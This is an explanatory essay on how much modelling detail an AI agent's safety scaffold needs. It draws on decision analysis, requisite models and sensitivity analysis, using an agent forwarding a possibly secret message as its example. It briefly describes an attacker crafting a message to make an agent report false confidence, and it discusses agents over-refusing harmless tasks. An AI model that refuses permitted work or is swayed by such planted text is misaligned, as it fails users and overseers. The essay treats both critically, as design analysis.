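# How much modelling detail an agent safety scaffold needs

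## Decision models, agent scaffolds and the kinds of detail

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes such a system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The program runs in a loop, which *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. The model either calls a tool or replies in text. If it calls a tool, the program adds the tool's output to the text that the model reads before its next step. A tool may be a command line, another company's booking system or a second agent.

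Mistakes can do more harm when a model has tools. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* that a chatbot mainly risks producing harmful or misleading text, whereas an agent with web access can publish and spread that text. Agents can also delete files and send money.

Developers can train a model to behave more safely, or they can build protection around it. Engineers use "scaffold" broadly for the software around a model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, mentions scaffolds that add written reasoning, criticism from a second model call, or a division of the task into parts. A safety scaffold consists of the prompts, structured steps, checks or extra model calls used to keep an agent's actions safe without changing the trained model.

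Safety scaffolds take several forms:

- A safety prompt is a written instruction to consider risks before acting.
- A reasoning diagram is a graph of causes and effects that the agent consults before it acts, as in causal influence prompting, the method of Hahm and colleagues.
- A computed check works out a number, such as the estimate of future risk in *DreamGuard* (2026), and allows or stops the action accordingly.
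- A fixed rule is ordinary program code that blocks an action whenever a stated condition holds, for example a refund above $50 that nobody has approved.

### Decision models

Each of these depends on some view of what the agent could do, what might happen and how good or bad that would be. A decision model is an explicit written version of that view, listing the options, the uncertain events, their probabilities and the value of each outcome. The practice comes from decision analysis, a discipline that emerged in the 1960s and applies the mathematics of choice to practical problems, mostly in business. The textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (McNamee and Celona, 2008) reduces the contents of a model to three questions: what the alternatives are, what information describes them, and what value should decide between them.

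The textbook also distinguishes good decisions from good outcomes. An agent that forwards a private message without reading it makes a bad decision, even if it happens to leak nothing. We can therefore learn little about a scaffold from one lucky run.

A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, all things considered. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each one weighted by its probability:

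EU(a) = p(x₁) × u(a, x₁) + p(x₂) × u(a, x₂) + …

Here *a* is the option, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the possible outcomes of the uncertain event. The usual rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility. The probabilities describe what a person knows, so two people can assign different probabilities without either being wrong. McNamee and Celona imagine three people judging an oil prospect. The company president, drawing on long experience, gives it a 20 percent chance. An analyst who has just studied the seismic data gives it 60 percent, and a worker at the site, where the drill has just struck oil, gives it 100 percent.

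Their running example is Positronics, a semi-fictional maker of scientific instruments that is deciding whether to bid against a single rival for a contract, which goes to the lower bidder. It can bid $300,000, $500,000 or $700,000, or stay out. The rival will bid $400,000, $600,000 or $800,000, with probabilities 0.35, 0.50 and 0.15. Building the instruments will cost $200,000, $400,000 or $600,000, with probabilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, so the expected cost is $400,000.

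A bid of $500,000 has a 65 percent chance of winning and earns $100,000 on average if it wins, so its expected profit is $65,000. A bid of $700,000 earns $300,000 on average if it wins, but it has only a 15 percent chance of winning, so its expected profit is $45,000. A bid of $300,000 always wins but loses $100,000 on average. The sums are small for the company, so its president is content to go by expected profit, which makes $500,000 the best bid.

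A decision tree shows this calculation in full. Squares mark decisions, circles mark uncertain events, and every possibility has its own branch. Each path from left to right ends in a value. To solve the tree, the analyst works backwards from the right-hand edge, replacing each circle with its expected value and each square with the value of its best branch. The Positronics tree has 28 endpoints, nine for each bid and one for staying out. Adding another three-way uncertainty to every bid would increase the number of endpoints to 82.

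An influence diagram is a graph whose nodes are decisions, uncertain events and values, and whose arrows show how they are related. It represents the same problem with four nodes: the company's bid, the rival's bid, the cost and the profit. The probabilities and formulas are attached to the nodes but not drawn. An arrow between two uncertain events means that knowing one would help to estimate the other, and an arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker will have that information when choosing.

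Neither arrow has to represent a cause. McNamee and Celona allow an arrow from a company's sales in 2005 to its sales in 2003, because knowing the later figure would help someone estimate the earlier one. A causal influence diagram (CID) can't include that arrow, because its arrows run from cause to effect. Hahm and colleagues use CIDs, with chance nodes for outside factors, decision nodes for the agent's choices and utility nodes for its objectives.

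### A message that may contain a secret

Suppose an agent runs a person's phone, and the user asks it to forward the latest message to someone else. The message contains a secret with probability *p*. Hahm and colleagues describe a similar test task, in which the latest message holds a verification code. The agent can forward the message, ask the user first, or refuse. The utilities below are illustrative rather than measured.

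| Option | Harmless message (probability 1 − p) | Secret in the message (probability p) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 10 | −90 |
| Ask the user first | 8 | −2 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

On one reading of the figures, forwarding a harmless message benefits the user by 10, while leaking a secret does nine times as much damage. Asking subtracts 2 for the interruption, whatever the answer. The user then approves a harmless message, for a total of 8, or stops one containing a secret, for a total of −2. This assumes the user spots the secret. Refusing scores zero in both columns, but when the message is harmless it gives up a gain of 10, and this is how the model accounts for over-refusal (declining or interrupting a harmless task).

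Weighting each column by its probability gives:

- Forward: 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p
- Ask: 8(1 − p) − 2p = 8 − 10p
- Refuse: 0

The choice between acting, asking and holding back is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program. LookOut used the text of a message to estimate the probability that the reader wanted an appointment, then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. The expected utility of each option was linear in that one probability, as it is for the forwarded message. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) uses the same form for any number of candidate actions, each with its own intercept and slope.

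Language models can now supply the probabilities as well. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to output a probability for each possible user intention and to predict how the user would answer a question. Their method then subtracts a penalty for each question from the expected gain from its answer.

### Five kinds of detail

A designer could make the message model "more detailed" in different ways. In *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, which first appeared in 1993, Poh and Horvitz (2013) call any such addition "refinement" and distinguish three kinds. Quantitative refinement improves the numbers, conceptual refinement sharpens the definitions of events and options, and structural refinement adds or removes conditioning variables and dependencies. Their example is a host who must choose between an indoor and an outdoor party when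 it may rain. For agents, it helps to count variables and dependencies separately, which makes four kinds, and to add a fifth, the frequency of updating, which hardly matters in the party example.

**Number of variables.** The host might add wind speed to the model. The agent's designer might add the sender, the recipient, or whether the user has shared similar messages before. Each added yes-or-no variable doubles the number of endpoints in the full tree. The message model has six endpoints, two for each option, so five more of these variables would bring the total to 192.

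**Fineness of distinctions.** A model can keep the same variables but divide their values more finely. Poh and Horvitz split "rain" into "drizzle" and "downpour", which changes the host's choice. With rain as a single category and a 40 percent chance of it, the indoor party has an expected utility of 0.61 and the outdoor party 0.60. When the host considers drizzle separately, and judges an outdoor party in drizzle to be slightly better than a washout, the outdoor party rises to 0.62 while the indoor party stays at 0.61. The message model could split "secret" into an expired login code, a live one and a bank password, each with its own damage. A model can also include finer options, such as holding the party on the porch or forwarding the message with the code blacked out.

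A distinction must also be clear before it is useful to add finer ones. McNamee and Celona recommend imagining a clairvoyant who can see every fact, including future ones, but has no expertise. If the clairvoyant would need to ask what a term means before answering a question that uses it, the definition is too loose. For example, "contains a secret" fails this test until someone decides whether a home address counts. Hong and colleagues found the same fault in 24 percent of the 80 agent security and safety benchmarks they reviewed. These benchmarks gave only high-level goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without explaining the key term.

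**Dependencies between variables.** The sender's identity helps the agent only if the model connects it to another variable, such as the chance of a secret. An automated message from a bank is more likely to hold a login code than a note from a friend, and an arrow from sender to secret records this. Arrows increase the number of probabilities a model needs. Positronics treats its own cost and the rival's bid as independent, so the analyst needs four probabilities, two for each three-way uncertainty (the third follows because they sum to one). If the same component prices affected both, an arrow between them would raise the count to eight.

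**Numerical precision.** An analyst might enter the chance of a secret in a model as "unlikely", "about 5 percent" or 0.047. Words are the least precise of these, and people tend to underestimate how imprecise they are. McNamee and Celona report from seminars with senior executives that one person may take "unlikely" to mean 20 to 30 percent and another less than 5 percent. Precision is also a question for utilities, since an analyst could spend a day establishing whether a leak should be scored −90 or −70. Poh and Horvitz treat refining probabilities and refining preferences as separate forms of quantitative refinement, and an analyst may need a lot of one and very little of the other.

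**Frequency of updating.** The host decides once, but an agent may take dozens of steps, and each tool result can add relevant information. Before the agent opens the message, *p* can reflect only how often messages of that sort contain secrets. After the agent has read a live login code, *p* is close to 1. A scaffold might build its model at the start and keep it unchanged, revise it after every step, or revise it only when something relevant turns up. Hahm and colleagues take the last approach, letting the agent choose at each step whether to update its diagram. *DreamGuard* carries a compact summary of the situation from step to step, because a check that looks mainly at the current action can miss risk that builds up over a sequence.

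A scaffold can have a lot of one kind of detail and little of the others. A reasoning diagram may name twenty variables but contain no numbers, while a computed check may use a single probability given to three decimal places. The evidence is hard to interpret when a designer adds several kinds of detail at once. For example, replacing a safety prompt with a diagram that the agent revises as it works adds variables, dependencies and updates, so a better safety score will not show which of them helped.

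Adding detail also takes more model calls and time, and sometimes tries the user's patience, yet much of it doesn't change the decision. Replacing the three possible production costs in the Positronics tree with their average, $400,000, wouldn't change any bid's expected profit. But splitting "rain" into two cases in the party example changed the decision to holding the party outdoors.

Researchers have begun to test agents on this difference. Ask2Decide, the benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), gives an agent an incomplete brief and a person to question. A solver, a program that computes the best plan, labels each missing fact with its regret, which is how much worse the decision is without it. No human judge has to decide whether a question was worth asking. The designer of a safety scaffold is looking for what the decision theorist Lawrence Phillips called a requisite model,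 one with enough in it to resolve the problem at hand. That means applying a similar test to every variable, distinction, arrow, decimal place and update, by asking whether it would change what the agent does and whether that change justifies including it.

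## Enough detail and too much: requisite models and the costs of over-modelling

In *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984), Phillips requires a requisite model to be sufficient in form and content. The form is the model's structure, including the objectives, options and uncertain events, and the content is what fills in that structure, chiefly the probabilities and values. He sets no target for the number of variables. A model of a market might be requisite for one company but have far too little detail for another that faces a different choice.

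### A board that could not decide

The idea came from a consulting job that Phillips first wrote up in *Requisite decision modelling* (1982). A medium-sized British manufacturer earned 70 percent of its revenue from one product, which had nearly killed a user. The managing director feared a government ban and wanted a safer design. He took the proposal to his board 11 times in 11 months, and the board rejected it every time. The new design was also risky, because it was still a conventional product and competitors using microchips might take its market.

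Phillips interviewed the sales, finance and production managers and drew a decision tree with two options, changing the design or keeping it. The tree covered three uncertainties: when the rival technology would become a threat, when the company's own version would be ready, and how well the new product would sell. When the managing director saw the draft, he or she remembered that an earlier product launch had gone badly, so Phillips added an event for a clear or troubled launch to the new-product side only. The finished tree had 20 paths for the new product and 30 for the old one, not counting extra branches for the profit calculations.

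In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, Phillips (2025) reports that the new product had an expected value of £81.6 million and the old one £77.2 million. At the next board meeting, three directors disputed several of the probabilities, so Phillips tried out their views on a portable computer. The model still favoured the new product with any two of the directors' changes. It favoured the old one with all three, but no director believed all three, and the board approved the new design at that meeting. The directors never settled their disagreement about the probabilities, but they learned that it didn't affect the choice, so more work on the numbers would have gained them nothing.

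The event that the managing director remembered also suggested an option that wasn't in the tree, which was to spend money to make sure of a clear launch. He put the chance of a clear launch at 60 percent, and a clear launch was worth £88.8 million. These figures imply about £70.8 million for a troubled launch, which is less than the value of the old product. He asked whether he could justify spending up to £11.6 million on ensuring a clear launch, and Phillips agreed. That sum is the difference in value between a clear launch and the old product, so if the company spent any more, the old product would be the better choice. A guaranteed clear launch was worth only £7.2 million more than the launch already in the tree. The managing director thought he could come close to a guarantee for less than half of the £11.6 million, and he hired a design consultant.

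This is a single case, told by the consultant, and the managing director who guided the probabilities had wanted the new design from the start. It shows that people can agree on an action without agreeing on the inputs, but it can't establish that the action was right or that a smaller tree would have failed.

### How Phillips knows when to stop

The 1984 theory describes model-building as a loop. The analyst shows the group a version of the model, someone feels uneasy about the result, and the group looks for what is missing or wrong. Sensitivity analysis, varying the inputs to see whether the recommended action changes, helps bring out new ideas. Phillips gives two signs that the loop can end.

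One sign that a model is detailed enough is that the participants have no new intuitions about the problem. Phillips formed this view after learning how Cameron Peterson, of the consulting firm Decisions and Designs, had worked with Westinghouse's elevator division. Peterson expected a small team, but got about 20 managers. Over three days they built a model together and agreed on the results, although they still disagreed about some of the inputs.

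The other sign is that the accountable decision-maker no longer feels uneasy about what to do. Robb Wilmot, the head of the British computer company ICL, had £200 million to spend on alternatives to mainframes. A few days after building a model with a group, he visited Phillips to try out different assumptions. After several rounds he told Phillips to close the computer because he now knew what to do, though Phillips never found out what he decided.

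Unease can also reveal that a model has too little detail. Phillips helped a healthcare company compare imaging agents, which make MRI scans clearer. The experts agreed on the data but not on how much weight each benefit and side effect deserved, because that depended on the patient. Phillips asked them to imagine a typical patient, obtained a set of weights and was ready to finish. The experts objected that the model wouldn't apply to many of their patients, and eventually described eight types of patient, each with its own weights. Phillips had taken the idea of a typical patient from his work with drug regulators, who decide for whole populations, but the radiologists needed finer distinctions because they decide for one person at a time.

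Both signs can mislead. A group may run out of ideas because everyone is tired or has overlooked the same thing, and a wrong model can be reassuring. *A theory of requisite decision models* recommends including people with different views, making good use of argument between them, and having a neutral specialist run the process, which offers some protection against these errors.

Phillips distinguishes a requisite model from both an optimal and a satisficing one. An analyst who wanted an optimal model would keep improving it while any error might remain. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that meets a set standard, without searching for the best. The board went beyond satisficing when it used the new-product tree to look for the better option by expected value, but it stopped short of an optimal model because the remaining disagreements couldn't change the choice.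 The contrast with satisficing is less sharp than Phillips suggests, since he also calls requisite models "good enough", though he is judging the model and Simon was judging the option.

### Adequate for which job?

A model's purpose also affects which kinds of detail it needs. Henry Weil, a consultant who built simulation models of companies, objected to judging every model by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches past data. Weil (1983), in *What is an Adequate Model?*, proposes four tests instead:

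- Is the cost of the model in proportion to what is at stake?
- Do managers trust it enough to base important decisions on it?
- Are its results specific enough to act on?
- Are the decisions it recommends correct?

He illustrates the argument with two models that his firm built for the same life insurance division, five years apart.

| | 1975 model | 1980 model |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How fast should one product group grow? | How should the division market all its products? |
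| Variables | About 600 | About 1,000 |
| Emphasis | The many causes of sales and profits | Six product groups, three markets and four sales channels |
| Significant simulations | 100 | 500 |

The 1980 model was larger, but it treated customer retention in less detail. The 1975 model calculated how many customers would keep their policies from factors such as service quality and sales force experience. In the 1980 model, the analysts supplied that figure as an input. They could therefore use the 1975 model to forecast, while the 1980 model was better suited to comparing marketing plans under different assumptions. Both models matched most of the historical data they were compared with to within about 10 percent.

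Weil rated both projects as successes, but he was judging his own firm's work. The differences between the two models support his point that different jobs need different details. He didn't compare either model with a smaller one, so we can't tell from these projects whether 600 variables were too many.

### What extra detail costs

Every detail added to a model takes time to build and to supply with numbers. *Information Issues in Model Specification* explains, with examples from production planning and network routing, that extra information often improves decisions by less and less, so an imprecise model based on partial information may be more appropriate than a detailed and accurate one. The paper is partly about real-time decisions, where gathering information also causes delay.

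The number of judgements a designer has to make can grow much faster than the number of variables. In the message model, the chance of a secret is a single number. If it depended on five yes-or-no facts, such as whether the sender is a bank and whether the recipient is in the user's contacts, the designer would need 32 numbers, one for each combination. Some combinations would be so rare that the designer would have almost no examples of them. Page, Thompson and Koehler point out in *Sic Semper Simulation* (2021) that unnecessary detail can also slow a model down and make it harder to maintain.

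More inputs also give the designer more chances to be wrong. Suppose an agent estimates the chance of harm by multiplying three probabilities: that the message contains a secret, that the recipient shouldn't see it, and that the recipient would misuse it. If each estimate is typically off by 20 percent and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by about 35 percent. To bring the product's error back to 20 percent, the agent would have to estimate each part to within about 11 percent. Splitting the estimate improves accuracy only if the parts are that much easier to judge than the whole.

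Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, studied this effect in models that nobody can check against data. They treat each input as uncertain, run the model many times with different values, and divide the variance of the results among the inputs. With three inputs, the shares add up as follows:

S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₂₃ + S₁₂₃ = 1

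S₁ is the share of the variance due to input 1 alone, and S₁₂ is the share that arises only when inputs 1 and 2 act together. An input matters if its own share, plus its part in any combinations, exceeds 5 percent. A model's two "effective dimensions" are the number of inputs that matter and the number of inputs in the largest combinations needed to explain 99 percent of the variance. Adding detail generally raised both dimensions and made the results more uncertain. The same tendency appeared in more than two million artificial models with many different mathematical forms.

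One of their real examples follows radioactive material as it leaks from a waste store, through a buffer and the surrounding rock, into drinking water. The number of inputs that mattered rose from one to two, then five, then six. Uncertainty grew at every stage, most of all between the buffer and the rock. Puy and colleagues conclude that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer rather than the dose to people, which is much harder to predict. An agent's designer could similarly check whether a message contains a login code rather than estimate what a stranger might do with it.

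Extra detail doesn't always widen the range of results. When Puy and colleagues added vaccination to a simple epidemic model, the uncertainty hardly changed, although it grew when they added several vaccination strategies. A narrow range can also be misleading. Their irrigation example depends on the rate at which a crop loses water, for which scientists have about 50 competing equations, and two of the most popular can differ by a factor of two or more. A model that uses only one equation gives a narrower range because it ignores this disagreement. A wider range matters to a decision only if it includes values that would change the choice.

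Third, people lose track of why an overly detailed model gives the answer it does. Ale and Slater (2023), in *Complexity for complexity*, argue that the more closely a safety model resembles a real system, the harder it becomes to understand, until people need a simpler model to explain the detailed one. They accept that such a model can still be useful, because analysts can run it faster than real time and see rare failures before they happen. But finding a failure's cause may be as hard in the model as in the real system. Guidance for tuberculosis modellers, *Improving the quality of modelling evidence used for tuberculosis policy evaluation*, also warns that complexity can make errors harder to find and surprising results harder to explain.

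Ale and Slater's starkest example is the Dutch tax office, which used a self-learning program to look for fraud in childcare allowance claims. The program selected its own indicators from a large set of personal data and associated fraud most strongly with low-income single parents of colour. The office wrongly stopped payments to about 30,000 people, pushing their families into poverty. A consultant had advised the office to monitor the program continuously because its behaviour was unpredictable, but officials ignored the advice. Ale and Slater think a simple statistical analysis, using variables the office controlled, would have been better. Officials could still have chosen discriminatory variables, but it would have been easier to see which ones they had chosen.

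They also doubt that more sophisticated models would prevent many serious accidents. In the fires and air crashes they discuss, senior managers already knew that someone had violated a basic engineering principle. Flammable cladding had contributed to several fires before the one at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people. An agent designer would make a similar mistake by adding an elaborate risk diagram to a program that can still send money without approval.

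Finally, detail can make a model look more accurate than it is. Basu and Andrews (2013), in *Complexity in Mathematical Models of Public Health Policies*, warn that complex models can fit real-world data more easily without being more accurate or reliable. Puy and colleagues suggest that people may trust detailed models partly because they are hard to test. If one run takes days, nobody can run the model thousands of times to see how uncertain its results are. Puy complains in the University of Birmingham's *Number-crunching maths models may give policy makers major headache* that modellers tend to keep adding detail without doing such tests. An agent that reports a risk of 0.047 beside a diagram with twenty nodes may seem more careful than one that reports "about 5 percent", even if both figures are guesses.

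### When more detail helps

Some experienced modellers have had more trouble with models that were too simple. Lyneis's *Increasing the Effectiveness of Corporate Policy Models* (1981) describes a model his firm built for a technical services company. The company adopted most of its recommendations. But when the managers began a five-year plan a year later, the model was no use because it didn't separate their two main product lines or their three stages of production. They then made several decisions that conflicted with the model's original advice. A more detailed model for an insurance company was still useful a year later, when that company wrote its own five-year plan.

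Some of the detail served only to win people over. An electricity company rejected a model in which generating capacity grew smoothly, because real capacity jumps whenever a new plant opens. Lyneis's team argued that the jumps wouldn't affect the comparison between strategies, but added them anyway. Managers at another insurer insisted on separating two categories of salesmen, which took considerable effort and didn't change the model's behaviour.

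In other cases, detail changed the results. The first insurance model initially showed little difference in profit between strategies, because the team had assumed that too many costs varied with the volume of business. The team then treated too many costs as fixed and got differences nobody could believe. It had to divide the expenses into finer categories to estimate how each one varied.

Lyneis and Weil worked for the same firm, Pugh-Roberts Associates, and seem to describe the same insurance project, since both mention a "1/80 strategy". Their evidence therefore overlaps. Lyneis also warns that excessive detail is expensive and can hide the essential structure of a problem. His firm began large projects with a fairly simple model, then used what it learned to choose which details to add. Loucks (2016), in *Model complexity*, recommends the same order, but in his experience starting simple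 and adding complexity only when needed was what built trust and understanding. What earns trust evidently depends on the audience, and in either case trust is weak evidence that a model is right.

The objection to simple models is stronger when they leave out something that affects the answer. In health economics, a cohort model moves a whole group of patients between a few states, such as healthy, ill and dead, while a patient-level simulation follows simulated patients one by one. Caro, Getsios and Möller (2007) argue in *Regarding Probabilistic Analysis and Computationally Expensive Models* that cohort models are rarely suitable for real decisions because they need "gross oversimplifications". For example, they typically add one year to a group's average age every year, but if older patients die sooner, the survivors' average age rises by less than a year each year. Cohort models may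 also allow only one event per time step, whereas a real patient can fall ill, enter hospital and die on the same day.

Caro and his co-authors add that a detailed model needn't be slow. Their diabetes simulation took 2.1 minutes to follow 1,000 patients, compared with 2.6 minutes for their older cohort model. In *Decision Models Need to be “Fit for Purpose” for Decision-Making* (2007), Griffin, Claxton and colleagues reply that a complex simulation may need 10,000 patients to give one stable estimate. Repeating it with 10,000 sets of inputs to measure how uncertain the decision is would take 100 million simulated patients. In their review of British health assessments, 16 of 24 cohort models included this kind of uncertainty analysis, but only one of six patient-level models did.

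Griffin and colleagues also ask why anyone who wants maximum realism would stop at individual patients rather than modelling their cells or atoms. Despite the tone of their letters, both sides want a model to be as realistic as the decision requires. Griffin and colleagues accept that some diseases call for patient-level simulation, but they want analysts to justify its extra burden by its effect on the decision.

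Other health research confirms that a model's structure can affect decisions. In *Impact of Structural Differences on the Modeled Cost-Effectiveness of Noninvasive Prenatal Testing*, Salisbury, Pearce and colleagues found that different model structures produced very different estimates of cost-effectiveness, and different conclusions about whether the test was good value. Choosing a simple structure can therefore change the conclusion, though this doesn't mean that the most detailed structure was right.

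Simplifying a model can also bias its answer. *Decision-analytic models in the economic evaluation of community health worker programmes globally*, a systematic review, warns that simple models may omit benefits such as empowerment and fairer access to health, and so undervalue the programmes. A safety scaffold that counts completed tasks and leaked passwords could similarly give no weight to the embarrassment of someone mentioned in a private message. Including that person's interests would be worthwhile even if it made the model less tidy.

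### Stopping rules for an agent

Phillips's method depends on a person who has to live with the decision and answer for it. A phone agent about to forward a message has no board to consult and perhaps a few seconds to act. If it leaks a secret, the user and possibly the developer bear the consequences. Nothing in the agent corresponds reliably to the unease Wilmot felt before he understood his options.

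A designer could try to imitate Phillips's other sign by prompting the agent to list possible harms until it had no more to add, but the length of the list wouldn't show whether it contained the harms that matter. A language model can often produce another plausible item, and a long list of remote dangers could lead it to refuse harmless tasks. It might also stop early because the prompt asked for five items.

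A more promising approach is for the scaffold to stop adding detail once further additions no longer change whether the agent would forward the message, ask the user or refuse. Ordinary program code can compare the agent's choice before and after each addition. The board in the 1982 case stopped for much the same reason. Weil's test of specificity suggests a similar limit on detail. If the agent would ask the user about any kind of secret, it doesn't need to distinguish a login code from a bank password.

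This test has a serious gap because it covers only details that someone has thought of. Varying the numbers in Phillips's first draft would never have revealed the risk of a troubled launch, which the managing director raised from memory. A scaffold also needs a way to find what its model has left out. The designer can draw on past incidents, ask people with different jobs to criticise the model, or have a second language model argue against the proposed action. The second model is a weaker substitute for a varied group if it tends to miss the same things as the first.

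Asking an agent how confident it is may not be a reliable way to decide when it has thought enough, partly because its confidence and its model of the situation come from the same source. If the agent hasn't noticed that the recipient is a stranger, that fact can't lower its confidence. The text it reads may also affect its answer, so an attacker could send a message designed to make the agent feel sure, or at least report that it is.

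Even accurate confidence wouldn't be enough to choose an action, because it doesn't measure the stakes. Suppose the agent is 95 percent confident that a message is harmless, and that this figure is correct. With the illustrative utilities from the message model, forwarding has an expected utility of 5 and asking has one of 7.5, so the agent should ask even though it is almost certain that the message is safe.

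A designer can make an agent's confidence estimates more useful by checking them against results. If the agent assigns each message in a group a 5 percent chance of containing a secret, about 5 percent of those messages should contain one. In other fields, such checks face what Ale and Slater call the denominator problem. A railway can count the trains that pass a red signal, but the count means little without the number of trains that approached one and stopped. Ale and Slater also ask how anyone can validate risk estimates that an AI system extracts from accident reports, since the system acts as an expert without professional credentials. A developer who tests an agent on thousands of simulated messages can count both the leaks and the opportunities for a leak, but the results will apply only to messages like those tested.

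Phillips's signs remain useful for the scaffold's designers, who are accountable for it and have time to disagree about which variables it needs. They could also record their reasons. *Can We Make Health Economic Decision Models as Simple as Possible* (2025) presents a tool called SMART, which helps health modellers justify their simplifications and explain the consequences. Scaffold designers might similarly record that the scaffold leaves out the sender's identity, and why, so that someone investigating a leak would know where to look.

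A running agent can bring an accountable person back into the decision by asking the user. But tapping "approve" is very different from exploring a model as Wilmot did. A user who gets twenty questions a day may approve them all without reading, and then asking is hardly safer than forwarding without asking.

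## Sensitivity analysis: finding the details that could change the action

Phillips used sensitivity analysis to bring out new ideas, but it can also show which details could change the action. *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (2012) distinguishes one-way analysis, which varies one input while the others stay fixed, from n-way analysis, which varies several at once. One-way analysis identifies the critical variables, while n-way analysis gives an idea of how robust the whole model is.

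Holtzman and Breese (1985) argue in *Exact Reasoning About Uncertainty* that sensitivity tests should guide the building of a model from the start, though many people run them only at the end to check the numbers. In their experience, decisions are more often hard because people consider too many issues than because they consider too few. Almost anyone can list things relevant to a decision, even in an unfamiliar field, but even experts are bad at picking out the few that matter to a particular decision-maker. For example, whether a car's engineers used metric or English measurements is relevant to buying it, but a buyer who cares about fuel costs and never does repairs should leave that out of the model and concentrate on mileage.

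Importance therefore depends on preferences as well as facts. Holtzman's pilot program RACHEL, which helped infertile couples choose a treatment, modelled what the couple wanted before working out the probable results of each treatment. Holtzman and Breese describe the program without testing whether couples chose better with it, so their case rests on argument and the experience of practising analysts. The distinction still applies to a safety scaffold that prompts an agent to list possible harms, since the list won't show which harms should affect the agent's next action.

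### From a coarse model to a tornado diagram

McNamee and Celona demonstrate the full procedure with a disguised and simplified version of a week-long analysis of a medical equipment company. The company made two ageing blood monitors. It could keep selling both until they became obsolete, upgrade one, or completely redesign the other.

An analyst first needs to know exactly what each input means. McNamee and Celona check this with the clairvoyance test, which an input passes if an imaginary clairvoyant could give its value without asking for clarification. "Production costs in 2010" fails, because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether to count depreciation and fixed costs, and whether to answer in today's dollars. For the phone agent, "contains a login code that still works when the recipient reads it" comes much closer to passing than "contains a secret". If two designers skip the test,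 one may put the chance of a secret at 0.05, thinking only of passwords, and the other at 0.3, because she also counts home addresses. No amount of data could narrow that range, because the designers mean different things by "secret".

The team gave each input a low, a middle and a high value. The true figure should have a 10 percent chance of falling below the low value, a 10 percent chance of exceeding the high value, and an equal chance of falling above or below the middle value. For the redesigned monitor's peak market share, the three values were 10, 20 and 40 percent. With every input at its middle value, the redesign was worth $27 million. The team then moved each of 19 inputs to its low value and its high value, keeping the others at their middle values.

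The difference between the two results is the input's swing. A tornado diagram draws each swing as a horizontal bar, from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom. In this case the longest bars were for the peak market share and whether the new design would work at all.

McNamee and Celona compare the bars by squaring each swing and dividing the result by the sum of all the squares, because the variances of independent inputs add up and the swings don't. By this measure, the top two inputs accounted for 87 percent of the uncertainty about the redesign and the top four for 96 percent. The figures are approximate, partly because an input whose only values are "works" and "doesn't work" has no 10 percent and 90 percent points.

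One-way analysis can understate the importance of inputs that move together, because a group can matter even when each of its members has a short bar. Pressure to cut medical spending would hold down the prices of all the company's monitors, old and new, so the team varied their price growth rates together. It also grouped the production costs and varied those together. For the redesign, grouping raised the share of uncertainty that came from price growth only from about 5 percent to 7 percent.

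After these tests, the team built a decision tree with only seven uncertainties. The redesign had an expected value of $25 million, compared with $22 million for the upgrade and $13 million for carrying on as before. McNamee and Celona report that reductions on this scale are normal. A diagram for a complicated problem may grow to 50 or 60 decisions and uncertainties, then shrink to 10 or 20 after discussion and to 5 to 10 after sensitivity analysis.

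### Inputs that change the value and inputs that change the action

A long bar in a tornado diagram means that the input has a large effect on the predicted value. Studying that input further may still not be useful, because the same action may be best at both ends of the bar.

*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Switzerland, which had to choose between three underground sites for its nuclear waste. One of the 13 criteria was erosion, measured by the chance that the repository would be exposed within a million years. The rate at which the rock is rising strongly affected that chance at all three sites, but the Nördlich Lägern site had the lowest chance of exposure whatever the rate turned out to be. None of the model's other uncertain inputs would have changed the choice on this criterion either,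 so a better erosion forecast would not have helped anyone to choose a site.

In the message model, by contrast, an input with no bar can change the action. So far, the benefit *B* of forwarding a harmless message has been 10, the penalty *c* for interrupting the user with a question has been 2, and the damage *L* from a leak has been 90. If the agent's middle estimate of *p*, the chance of a secret, is 0.1, then asking is worth 7, while forwarding and refusing are both worth 0. The ranges in this table are again illustrative.

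| Input | Low, middle, high | Value of asking at low and high | Best action at low and high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of a harmless message (*B*) | 5, 10, 20 | 2.5 and 16 | Ask, ask |
| Cost of interrupting (*c*) | 1, 2, 4 | 8 and 5 | Ask, ask |
| Chance of a secret (*p*) | 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 | 7.5 and 5 | Ask, ask |
| Damage from a leak (*L*) | 10, 90, 990 | 7 and 7 | Forward, ask |

The benefit of a harmless message has by far the longest bar, but asking is best throughout its range. The damage from a leak doesn't affect the value of asking, because in the model, a user who is asked will stop the leak. Yet it is the only input in the table that changes the action. If a leak would do very little harm, perhaps because the code has expired, the agent should forward the message without asking the user.

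The designer can avoid this trap by calculating the difference between two options, rather than the value of one:

EU(ask) − EU(forward) = *Lp* − *c*

*B* drops out of the difference because the user gets the benefit of a harmless message either way. A tornado diagram of it would have a long bar for *L* and none for *B*. McNamee and Celona deal with a similar problem when they trim decision trees. They note that the largest uncertainties often raise or lower every option by about the same amount, and suggest combining these into one or two nodes to leave room for those that affect the options differently.

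The difference formula also shows why the designer should vary important inputs together. If a leak would do damage of 30 rather than 90, asking is still best, by 7 to 6. If instead the interruption is a loss of 4 rather than 2, asking is best by 5 to 0. But with both changes, forwarding is best by 6 to 5. For Phillips's board, too, only all three directors' changes together reversed the model's recommendation.

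### Thresholds

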